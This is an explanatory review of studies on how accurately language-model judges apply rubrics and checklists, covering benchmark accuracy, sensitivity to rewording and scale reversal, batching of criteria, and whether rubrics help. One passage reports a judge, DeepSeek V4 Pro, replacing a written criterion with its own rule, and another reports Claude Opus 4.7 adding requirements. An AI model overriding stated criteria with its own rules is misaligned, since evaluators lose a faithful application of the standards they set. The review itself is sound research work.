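Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges on RuVerBench, a benchmark they published in June 2026. It contains 2,458 cases, each with a piece of work by an AI model and one criterion. The work is a research report in 1,615 cases and the full record of a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, in the other 843. Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

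The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the judges, averaged over four types of criteria in each domain.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
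| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The human figures are the average of the two groups' scores against the final labels. They slightly overstate how well people did, because whenever both groups agreed on a label, it became the final one.

Llama 3.1 8B, which is close in size and age to Bagaria and colleagues' judge, did little better than guessing on research reports. Small size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 3.5 9B is barely larger and reached 88%. Qwen is a newer model and, unlike Llama, it reasoned before answering.

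If a judge is 90% accurate on each criterion and its mistakes are independent, it will get every item on a ten-item checklist right only 35% of the time. The benchmark leaves out criteria that depend on subjective preferences or that people couldn't label reliably, and judges might do worse on those.

Peng and colleagues read through leading models' mistakes and found two common types. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence. For example, a criterion asked the agent to combine similar software tests into one reusable test, and GPT-5.4 passed it after the agent had done this for only some tests, overlooking the repetitive ones that remained. Other judges added requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described the right GitHub filters because the report didn't explicitly call them a necessary mitigation measure.

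In another case, a criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English, on the grounds that the user had written in English. The judge replaced the written criterion with its own, usually sensible, rule that an agent should match the user's language.

Leading model judges mostly make different mistakes. When Peng and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in pairs, the two judges' errors overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. A second model could therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes.

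Asking the same judge repeatedly helps less, because a majority vote removes random errors but reinforces consistent ones. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the coding criteria. The majority vote was therefore always wrong on these criteria, while a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time.

GPT-4o, a common choice of judge for years, had more trouble with shorter texts. Its accuracy was 56% on the harder part of *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for checking whether responses follow instructions.

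### The same criterion in different words

Bagaria and colleagues changed a criterion's meaning and checked whether the verdict changed. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, rephrased the criterion without changing its meaning, so a judge whose verdict changes must be wrong at least once.

One study used 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, written in both English and Korean. Each criterion had four forms. The first stated a requirement plainly, such as that the counsellor summarises in the final turn. The second stated the same requirement with negations, such as that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising. The third limited the requirement to certain situations with an "if" clause, and the fourth did so with an exception.

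Six inexpensive models judged 144 short test conversations, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest level. With English criteria, they gave different verdicts on between 2.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and 10.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of equivalent pairs. With Korean criteria, the range was 3.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) to 24.3% (GPT-5.4 nano). Some of the differences within pairs are random variation, particularly for GPT-5.4 nano, which was also the least consistent when Han and Kim repeated the same request.

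Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that always reasons first, gave different verdicts in 0% to 3.5% of cases, depending on the language and the pair of forms. But 9.5% of its verdicts were missing, mostly because it ran out of space for its reply.

In one case, the counsellor summarised in the final turn, and Claude Haiku 4.5 received the negated criterion in Korean. The model correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarised, but then applied the criterion backwards and marked it as violated. A reader who checked only the model's account of the conversation would have missed the error.

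Han and Kim recommend phrasing Korean criteria positively where possible. However, Claude wrote their criteria and test conversations, and no person reviewed them before the experiment. If two forms of a criterion differ slightly in meaning, a change of verdict may be correct. The Claude judges may also have had an advantage because a related model wrote the material.

### Damaged and padded responses

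In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) tested whether scores across whole benchmarks change when the responses are made worse. They took responses that a judge had already scored on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted some, or added irrelevant ones.

Scores dropped sharply as the share of reversed sentences grew, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. This is compatible with the low rate of correct reversals in Bagaria and colleagues' experiment, because a benchmark score is an average, which can fall clearly while many individual verdicts stay the same. Even Qwen2.5-7B answered yes to 59% of the responses meant to meet a criterion and to only 40% of those meant to violate it. A benchmark that used this judge would give a lower score to the responses meant to violate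 the criterion, although the judge assessed both responses correctly in fewer than half of the pairs.

Padding had much less effect. Sharma and colleagues often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. The judge may not be at fault. If a checklist asks whether the response names the right drug, warns about side effects and recommends seeing a doctor, adding irrelevant sentences doesn't change the correct verdicts, and the score stays high because no criterion penalises padding. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend such tests to find what a rubric fails to cover.

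### Do more detailed instructions change the scores?

A full rubric may add little if the model already has its own idea of good writing. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested this at Microsoft with eight datasets that people had scored on 34 criteria in total. They gave the judges three levels of instruction:

- a generic request to rate quality from 1 to 5
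- the same request with the name of a criterion, such as "logicality"
- the name, a definition and a description of what earns each score

The researchers also tried using each response's perplexity as its quality score, without giving the model any instructions or asking it for a judgement. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, word by word, so a text the model predicts well has low perplexity.

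The table shows the Pearson correlation with the human scores, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A value of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Judge | Perplexity | Generic request | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
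| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.33 | – | – | 0.27 |

Naming the criterion helped most judges. Adding the definition and score descriptions made almost no difference for GPT-4 Turbo, helped Llama 3 8B and Mistral more, and made Phi-3 Medium worse. For Mistral and Prometheus 2, a model built for evaluation, perplexity matched people's ratings better than any prompt. On criteria about the quality of the text itself, such as fluency, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompting.

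Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that model judges may agree with people partly because the models prefer text like their training data. The perplexity result makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that a judge uses anything like perplexity when asked for a score.

The full rubric may also have had little effect because the model already interprets criteria such as "fluency" in roughly the same way as the rubric's author and the human raters. The rubric helped more where the criterion was unusual or its name was vague. On a set of machine-written stories with criteria such as logicality, the average correlation rose from 0.27 when the judge was given only the criterion's name to 0.34 when it was given the full rubric. For harmlessness, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93.

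These models are from 2023 and 2024, and the correlations can't show whether a current judge follows a definition that differs from its own. A rubric that defines a familiar word in an unusual way would test this better.

### Small edits that change verdicts

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scoring scale. The descriptions of good and bad work stayed the same, but 1 now meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a 2 where it previously gave a 4. The researchers subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back, then checked whether it matched the original score.

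A judge's scores can also change when the rubric stays the same, so Kim and colleagues ran the original rubric twice for comparison. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when they repeated the rubric and 80.8% when they reversed the scale. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. The two models had similar agreement after the reversal, but reversing the scale lowered Gemma's by 16.9 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 4.3.

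Agreement fell by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. GPT-5.4's drop ranged from zero on one benchmark to 15.5 points on another, which used a ten-point scale. In the text that models learn from, a higher number nearly always means better work, and this association evidently interferes with how they apply the written definition.

Judges do respond to the content of a rubric, and sometimes follow it even when it is bad. In *C2* (2026), a judge built on Qwen 3 8B used model-written rubrics to choose between responses. When the share of good rubrics fell from 90% to 10%, the judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%.

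Rubric edits that look harmless can change a model's judgements. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and reworded the criteria without changing their meaning. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, results tended to shift more for methods that used the rubric as written than for one that first converted it into a fixed scoring specification. *When Rubrics Backfire* shows that natural-looking edits can leave a judge's benchmark results unchanged but make it less accurate on other kinds of questions.

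The surrounding instructions also affect how accurately a judge applies a criterion. In the RuVerBench experiments, telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen 3.5 27B's accuracy on coding criteria by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Perhaps Qwen had been too lenient and Kimi was already strict enough. Someone who adjusts a prompt for one judge should test it before using it with another.

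### Checking several criteria in one call

A judge can also change its verdict on a criterion because of the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this by having four models check each criterion in a separate call and then the whole list in one call, with the same response and the same wording for each criterion.

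In one example, Qwen 3 14B judged a response that filled in a missing term about business ethics. It gave the response 3 out of 5 for factuality when it judged that criterion alone, and wrote that the underlying idea was accurate but lacked a citation. When it judged factuality alongside two other criteria, it gave 2 and wrote that the response offered no factual evidence. Its comprehension score, by contrast, rose from 3 to 4.

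The table shows the results on HealthBench, with up to ten criteria per response. The last two columns compare the verdicts with those of GPT-4.1.

| Judge | Same verdict in separate and joint calls | Separate verdict matches GPT-4.1 | Joint verdict matches GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.9% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 87.4% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 88.7% | 83.0% | 81.5% |
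| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 70.2% | 72.6% |

Random variation explains little of this, because each model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the same call. The changes also add up over a checklist. Qwen 3 32B gave the same verdict both ways 88.7% of the time, but only 36% of responses received the same verdict on every criterion.

Scoring criteria together instead of separately changed the scores more when the list was longer. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4 on each criterion, Qwen 3 32B's separate and joint scores differed by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones from other conversations also changed the scores.

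Separate verdicts are more stable, but the comparison with GPT-4.1 doesn't show that they are more accurate. For the two smallest models, the joint verdicts matched GPT-4.1 more often. Related criteria may give the judge useful context, for example by pointing it to a passage it would otherwise miss. GPT-4.1 is also a model judge, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

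In the same paper, researchers trained the models to check the whole list at once and give the same verdicts as when they checked each criterion separately. On ResearchQA, the share of responses for which Qwen 3 8B gave identical scores both ways rose from 22% to 59%. But after training on HealthBench, its whole-list verdicts matched GPT-4.1's 73% of the time, down from 77%.

Peng and colleagues could measure accuracy more directly because RuVerBench has human labels. They tested six models on a fifth of the benchmark, comparing one criterion per call with several. For research reports, putting four criteria in one call changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. For coding agents, every model became less accurate with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points, and by 35 points for GLM-5.1 with five.

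The exact size of these losses is uncertain. The coding sample contains only about 30 unmet criteria, spread over four categories, so a few verdicts can change the balanced accuracy a lot. Some of the loss may also come from badly formatted replies, since the researchers assigned a random label whenever a program couldn't read the verdict. But the losses with four or five criteria are too large and consistent to ignore. The average coding record is about seven times as long as the average research report, so a judge checking five criteria has to find evidence for each one scattered through a very long text.

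Separate calls also prevent a judge from basing one verdict on what it has just written about another criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them by default to avoid halo effects. These effects were weaker in Sunkavalli's essay judges when each criterion had its own call. When all the ratings come from one reply, as in Feuer and colleagues' experiment, criteria may correlate highly partly because earlier verdicts influenced later ones.

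Judging each criterion in a separate call means processing the whole record again each time. An average coding record in RuVerBench is 49,400 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so ten separate calls process about 494,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for a single call. For short texts, a single call for all the criteria may be accurate enough to justify using fewer tokens, which people can check by running both methods on a sample they have marked themselves. For long agent records, Peng and colleagues recommend small batches or one criterion at a time.

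## Does adding a checklist or rubric make a model's judgements more accurate?

A checklist or rubric makes some model judges more accurate and others less accurate. When Furuhashi and colleagues tested eight judges, checklists usually helped a little when the judge chose the better of two responses, but not consistently when it scored a single response. A written rubric often brings a model's grades for student work closer to teachers' grades, partly by changing how strictly the model marks. Filling in a checklist made ten of eleven models less accurate at fact-checking.

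### The first reported gains

The papers that introduced the best-known methods all reported improvements. With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries, higher than earlier automatic measures. CheckEval raised agreement between different model judges by 0.45 on average. With TICK, the model's judgement exactly matched a person's in 52.2% of cases, up from 46.4% when the model gave a score directly.

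Only the TICK result comes close to measuring what a checklist adds to accuracy. G-Eval's figure compares a whole method, including a much stronger model, with older measures. CheckEval's figure measures agreement between judges, not accuracy.

Even the TICK comparison may be confounded, because a judge that works through a checklist writes more before its verdict, and models often do better when they write out some reasoning first. To test whether the criteria themselves help, researchers have to let the judge without a checklist write out its reasoning too.

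### Eight judges, with and without a checklist

In August 2025, Furuhashi and colleagues compared model judgements made with and without a checklist. Without a checklist, the judges wrote a reason and then a verdict. With one, they answered yes, no or "not applicable" to each item and then gave a verdict, with no formula to combine the answers.

GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

- a baseline prompt that asked for concise, precise yes/no questions
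- a "specify" prompt that also told the model to consider possible answers
- a version with half as many items as the baseline
- a version with one and a half times as many
- a "self-refine" version, in which the model criticised its baseline checklist and rewrote it
- TICK's prompt, without its examples

For a question about the derivative of 2x² + 5x, the baseline prompt produced an item on whether the response applied the power rule correctly. The "specify" prompt produced one on whether the response reached 4x + 5.

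The pairwise test used LLMBar, a dataset of paired responses that includes some written to mislead model judges. Human raters agree on more than 90% of its pairs. For direct scoring, the judges rated 250 responses from InFoBench from 1 to 5. Three experts had rated the same responses, but their scores correlated with each other at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, so the human ratings were a much less certain standard than LLMBar's.

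Furuhashi and colleagues had each judge assess every case ten times. They compared using no checklist, always using one, and using one only when the ten verdicts disagreed enough. For pairs of responses, they measured disagreement by counting the votes for the less popular response, and the judge used the checklist if the count reached a set threshold. A seven-to-three split, for example, gave a count of 3. For direct scores, they measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ten scores.

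The table shows the pairwise results. The last column gives the number of checklist types, out of six, for which selective use made a statistically significant difference.

| Judge | Best setting | Worst setting | Significant results for selective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Specify | Self-refine | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Half or 1.5 times the length | No checklist | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Specify | No checklist | 0 |
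| Mistral Small 24B | TICK | No checklist | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Self-refine | No checklist | 6 |
| Ministral 8B | TICK | No checklist | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TICK | No checklist | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-refine | Half the length | 5 |

Six of the eight judges performed worst without a checklist, and none performed best without one. This ranking makes the benefit look larger than it is, because the six kinds of checklist resemble one another and the setting without one can easily come last by a small margin. For the smaller judges, Furuhashi and colleagues describe the improvement as slight, and suggest that a judge may already consider many of the same points without being told to.

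Selective use gave significant results in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. It may work better than using a checklist every time, because a checklist can overturn a correct verdict. But disagreement between repeated judgements identifies only the cases where the judge is unsure. If the judge picks the wrong response ten times out of ten, it never receives the checklist. The method also requires repeated judgements just to decide whether to use the checklist.

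In direct scoring, selective checklist use gave no significant result in any of the 48 combinations. Using no checklist was neither the best nor the worst setting for any judge, and the baseline checklist was the worst for four of them. An untested checklist could therefore make scores less accurate than using none.

The results for the two tasks may differ partly because of the data. With only 250 responses and experts who often disagreed, a small improvement in direct scoring would be hard to detect. A checklist may also be better suited to comparison, where the judge only has to find one requirement that one response meets and the other doesn't. To give a score, the judge must also decide how many points to deduct for a missed requirement.

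### Why good items can lower agreement

In one InFoBench task, the user asks which programming language a short piece of code is written in. Human raters gave one response 5 out of 5, and so did Qwen2.5 7B without a checklist. The model gave it a lower score when given a checklist with questions about whether the response identified the "printf" function as characteristic of C and whether it recognised the syntax of the conditional statement. The user hadn't asked for either explanation.

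Furuhashi and colleagues looked for items like these by removing them one at a time, using only Qwen2.5 7B because the analysis needed so many runs. They first measured whether each checklist as a whole had helped:

effect of the checklist = |human score − score without it| − |human score − score with it|

If people gave a response 4 on average and the judge gave it 2.5 without the checklist and 3.5 with it, the effect is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. A positive number means the checklist brought the judge closer to the human score.

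They then took the checklists with large effects in either direction and removed single items:

effect of removing an item = |human score − score with all items| − |human score − score without that item|

If the human score is 4 and removing one item moves the judge's score from 3.5 to 3.8, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. The effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which means the item had lowered agreement.

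| Checklists examined | What removing an item did | Pairwise comparison | Direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that had raised agreement | Lowered agreement | 1,079 of 2,018 items (53%) | 56 of 56 items (100%) |
| Those that had lowered agreement | Raised agreement | 3,847 of 9,157 items (42%) | 599 of 1,472 items (41%) |

Most of the changes were small. Removing an item usually didn't help, even when the checklist was harmful, so the harm rarely came from one bad item.

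The 56 out of 56 result is less impressive than it looks because Furuhashi and colleagues selected these checklists for having moved the judge at least 1.5 points closer to the human score on a five-point scale. After such a large improvement, almost any change is likely to move the judge's score away from it again. Running the judge a second time with the full checklist would show how much of the change is due to chance.

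They also read 204 of the items that had lowered agreement most. They considered 177 (87%) reasonable questions to ask about the response, and 77% of those overlapped with criteria people had written for the same task. Only about 10% covered too little of what mattered.

Furuhashi and colleagues conclude that the human scores may be part of the problem. People can agree that a letter should be about 250 words long and still not take off a point when it runs to 320. If the judge applies the criterion more strictly than people did, its score will differ from theirs. The low agreement among the InFoBench experts makes this explanation plausible.

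The judge may also have answered good questions wrongly, which would lower agreement. The same model, Qwen2.5 7B, got only about 60% of its verdicts on individual medical criteria right in Bagaria and colleagues' test. Furuhashi and colleagues could separate the two explanations by having people answer the same items and comparing their answers with the model's.

A question's effect also seems to depend on the rest of the checklist. For a task about making an email more professional, several checklists included a question about whether the email keeps a professional tone throughout. This question raised agreement in the baseline checklist but lowered it in the one made with TICK's prompt. Labelling individual questions as good or bad may therefore have limited use.

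### Using a checklist without gaining accuracy

A judge can rely on its checklist without being more accurate. Somov and colleagues, who tested whether models follow edited scaffolds, also measured accuracy with and without a scaffold. The table covers the eleven models they ran both ways, from Qwen 3 1.7B to Llama 3.1 70B.

| Task | Average accuracy without a scaffold | Average accuracy with a scaffold | Models that gained | Models that lost |
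|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 27% | 27% | 7 | 4 |
| Table claims | 41% | 47% | 7 | 4 |
| Fact-checking | 82% | 61% | 0 | 10 |

The averages with a scaffold leave out Qwen 3 235B, which has no result without a scaffold, so they differ slightly from the averages for all twelve models.

In chemistry, the models' grades matched the ones implied by an edited checklist 58% of the time, so the ticks clearly influenced the grades. But grades based on wrong ticks are usually wrong. Average accuracy stayed flat, with the exception of Qwen 3 32B, which rose from 29% to 40%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22% to 17%.

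These figures count only exact matches, so accuracy would not change if a checklist brought a model's grades from three points off to one point off. A measure that gives credit for near misses might show a benefit.

The gain on table claims is hard to interpret. Qwen 3 32B's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% with the scaffold, but 28% is well below chance, so the experimenters' program probably couldn't parse many of the replies it gave without one. The scaffold may have fixed the format of the answers more than the reasoning. Falcon 3 7B's accuracy fell from 86% to 56% when the scaffold was added.

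The loss on fact-checking is much larger and more consistent, and only Llama 3.1 8B avoided it. Before giving a verdict, the model has to reduce each written explanation to a yes or no. If the explanation is that a minister resigned from one post but kept another, for example, a yes or no loses that detail. The model also had no stated rule for combining the answers, which may have increased the loss.

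The paper doesn't give the prompt for the condition without a scaffold, so it is unclear how much the models could reason there. If they could reason freely in writing, the experiment compares two ways of thinking before the verdict. If they had to answer at once, the loss on fact-checking is even more striking.

### Short and detailed rubrics for student work

Studies of models grading student work usually vary how much of a rubric the model receives. The model often returns only a score, so these studies test rubrics as instructions more than as forms to fill in.

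Many of them use quadratic weighted kappa. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It squares each disagreement, so an error of two marks counts four times as much as an error of one. Unlike a rank correlation, it is lower when a judge is always too strict. Suppose a teacher gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation is 1, because both put the essays in the same order. The average squared disagreement is 1, compared with 3.5 if the model's scores were paired with the essays at random, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71.

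*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) compared no rubric, a 78-word rubric and the original 375-word rubric on 12,100 essays by learners of English. Experts had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. All three prompts asked only for a rating, so none allowed more reasoning than the others.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts more when given either the short or the long rubric than when given none. The long rubric improved agreement by less than 0.01 over the short one, although it added roughly 400 tokens to the prompt. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, agreement fell as the rubric became more detailed, because the model became more generous than the experts. Kappa was around 0.6 at best, well below the 0.8 to 0.9 that Yoshida gives as typical between experts.

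Part of the rubric's benefit may have come from explaining the scale. Yoshida converted each rating out of 5 into a band, with 3 as medium and anything higher as high. A model without the rubric had to guess what a 3 meant, so it could have ranked the essays just as well and still put many in the wrong band.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* by Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) provides stronger evidence for this explanation. They gave five open models either the full rubric text or a short prompt with only the scale and the names of any separate traits, such as grammar. The table shows kappa with the short prompt, then with the full rubric.

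| Judge | One overall score (ASAP 2.0) | Six traits (ELLIPSE) | Three traits (DREsS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.27 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.32 → 0.24 | 0.41 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.12 → 0.30 | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.07 |

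The full rubric improved every judge's overall scores. When the judges scored separate traits, the rubric lowered agreement for all five judges on DREsS and had mixed effects on ELLIPSE.

All the models marked more harshly than people did. In 14 of the 15 combinations in the table, kappa rose when the model became less harsh and fell when it became harsher. In the other, kappa stayed the same. For example, the full rubric reduced the average amount by which Llama 3.1 70B's scores fell below people's on ASAP 2.0 from 0.39 points to 0.05, and kappa rose. On DREsS, the gap grew from 0.19 to 0.34, and kappa fell.

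The rubric text may therefore have affected the models' strictness more than their ability to tell good essays from bad ones. Kucia and colleagues suggest estimating the model's average error from a small set of essays that people have marked, then adjusting its scores to correct for it. Reporting a rank correlation as well would show whether the rubric had also improved how the models ranked the essays.

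Frohn, Burleigh and Chen (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models*, had several off-the-shelf models score short high-school maths and English answers with three rubrics. The models' scores came closer to human scores as the rubrics became more detailed. On many questions, some models were nearly perfect.

A rubric also helped in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,200 answers from a university exam on computer commands. GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM 5 each graded the answers with a minimal prompt and with a rubric, giving a score and a justification. The rubric consistently improved the models' agreement with three instructors, and it made more difference than the choice of model. Gemini with the rubric did best, with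 an intraclass correlation of 0.888 (1 is perfect agreement).

It makes sense that a rubric helps here, because it gives the model the instructors' marking rules, which it couldn't have worked out from the student's answer. If a student chooses the right command but leaves out an option, a grader can't tell from knowledge of computing alone whether that deserves half the marks or a quarter. The instructors had also marked with a detailed rubric, refined over several terms from common student mistakes. By contrast, a capable model already has a fair idea of what makes an essay well organised, which may be why Yoshida's long rubric added so little to the short one.

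### RULERS and the value of marked examples

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* introduced a more elaborate method, RULERS, in January 2026. A model converts the rubric into a set of traits and 20 checklist items, which stays the same for every piece of work. The judge scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supports its scores with quotations, which a program checks against the text where possible. A formula then converts these results into a final score, using 200 examples that people have marked.

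The paper compares RULERS with CheckEval and with a judge that reads the rubric and gives a score directly. Every method has access to the rubric, so the comparison tests whether turning the rubric into a checklist improves on just reading it, not whether having a rubric helps.

CheckEval had a higher kappa than direct scoring in 9 of 16 combinations of four tasks and four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B), but a lower one with all four judges on DREsS. RULERS had a higher kappa than both methods in 14 of the 16 combinations. The two exceptions were Llama judges scoring summaries.

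Part of this lead comes from the marked examples. To check this, the researchers applied the same kind of adjustment to the other methods' final scores. The table shows kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Task | Direct score | CheckEval | Direct score, adjusted | CheckEval, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
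| Learners' essays (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Text from data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

CheckEval and direct scoring were almost level on all four tasks after the adjustment, which was based on human marks, though they had differed by as much as 0.13 before it. For this judge, then, most of the difference between the two methods came from how each used the scale.

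RULERS kept a large lead on both sets of essays, which suggests that its detailed answers contain useful information. But the adjustment formula received a score for each trait and other signals from RULERS, and only one final score per text from the other methods. With RULERS, it could therefore weight each trait to match the human marks. A fairer comparison would also give the formula CheckEval's separate answers.

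RULERS also used more tokens on the ASAP essays, averaging 4,812 per essay, including the prompt, compared with 1,421 for direct scoring. The direct judge could give a rationale but didn't have to. Requiring it to write an equally long analysis before its score might close some of the remaining gap.

The number of marked examples also matters. On summaries, RULERS reached a kappa of 0.28 with 50 examples, while adjusted direct scoring reached 0.36. RULERS moved ahead only once it had 150 examples. Removing any one of its three stages lowered kappa on every task, but the researchers didn't report a version that used no human marks, so we can't tell how accurate its checklist would be alone.

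### Which tasks and judges gain

Splitting a rubric into parts can make a judge less accurate, even when the parts cover the same criteria. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of prompting five model judges, including GPT-4.1, on persuasive essays, two sets of biology tasks and a set of attempts to get harmful answers from models. Putting the whole rubric in a single prompt worked best overall, and splitting criteria into smaller ones consistently did worse than simpler methods. Scoring a list of items sometimes helped with small models or with tasks that had many separate requirements.

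Newer judges also differ in how they respond to rubrics. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. They combined three levels of rubric (none, a summary and the full text) with three ways of reaching a mark. They asked the model to give a mark directly, to assess separate qualities first, or to choose a grade band and weigh the evidence for and against it. They also varied what they told the model about the usual spread of marks, which made 27 prompts in total.

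The study tested every level of rubric with every way of reasoning, so the two effects can be separated. For Gemini, the rubric accounted for 57% of the variation in accuracy between prompts. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, the rubric had no significant effect, while the way of reasoning accounted for 35% and 32% of the variation, respectively. Someone who added a rubric and step-by-step assessment to either of these two models at the same time could easily credit the rubric with a change that came from the reasoning.

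A large effect on accuracy can also be harmful. The most accurate combination of model and prompt included the full rubric at two of the universities and no rubric at the third. At one university, both the best combination (with GPT-5.4) and the worst (with Gemini) included the full rubric. The worst combination at each university was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark. Corsi and colleagues chose the best and worst prompts using the same essays they used to measure accuracy, only about 50 per university, so the real differences are probably smaller.

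A rubric seems most likely to help when it contains marking rules that the judge couldn't guess, as in the Linux exam. Even there, agreement with the instructors fell as the questions moved from simple file-reading commands to advanced system management. Checklists are also worth trying for pairwise comparison, especially when the judge gives different answers on repeated runs. A rubric or checklist seems less likely to help when a capable judge can already reach the verdict from the text, as in fact-checking.

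Anyone with some human-marked work can test whether a rubric helps on their own task. They can run the judge with and without the rubric, letting it reason for about the same length each time, and compare both the order and the average of its scores with the human marks. If only the average gets closer, shifting every score by a constant may help as much as the rubric.

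## How much does it matter who writes the rubric?

Who writes the rubric can affect accuracy more than which judge uses it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on difficult pairs of responses. Each judge was 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with a human-written rubric than with its own. When models write rubrics, they often leave out requirements that the user didn't state and add ones that don't matter. They write better criteria when they can see sample answers, but repeatedly revising a rubric without human labels can make it much worse.

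### Human and model rubrics on the same pairs

RubricBench, published in March 2026, contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each labelled with the one people preferred. The requests cover general chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following and safety. For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Most of the combined checklists have four to six items.

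The table shows how often each judge chose the response that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 27.3 (as published) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
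| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

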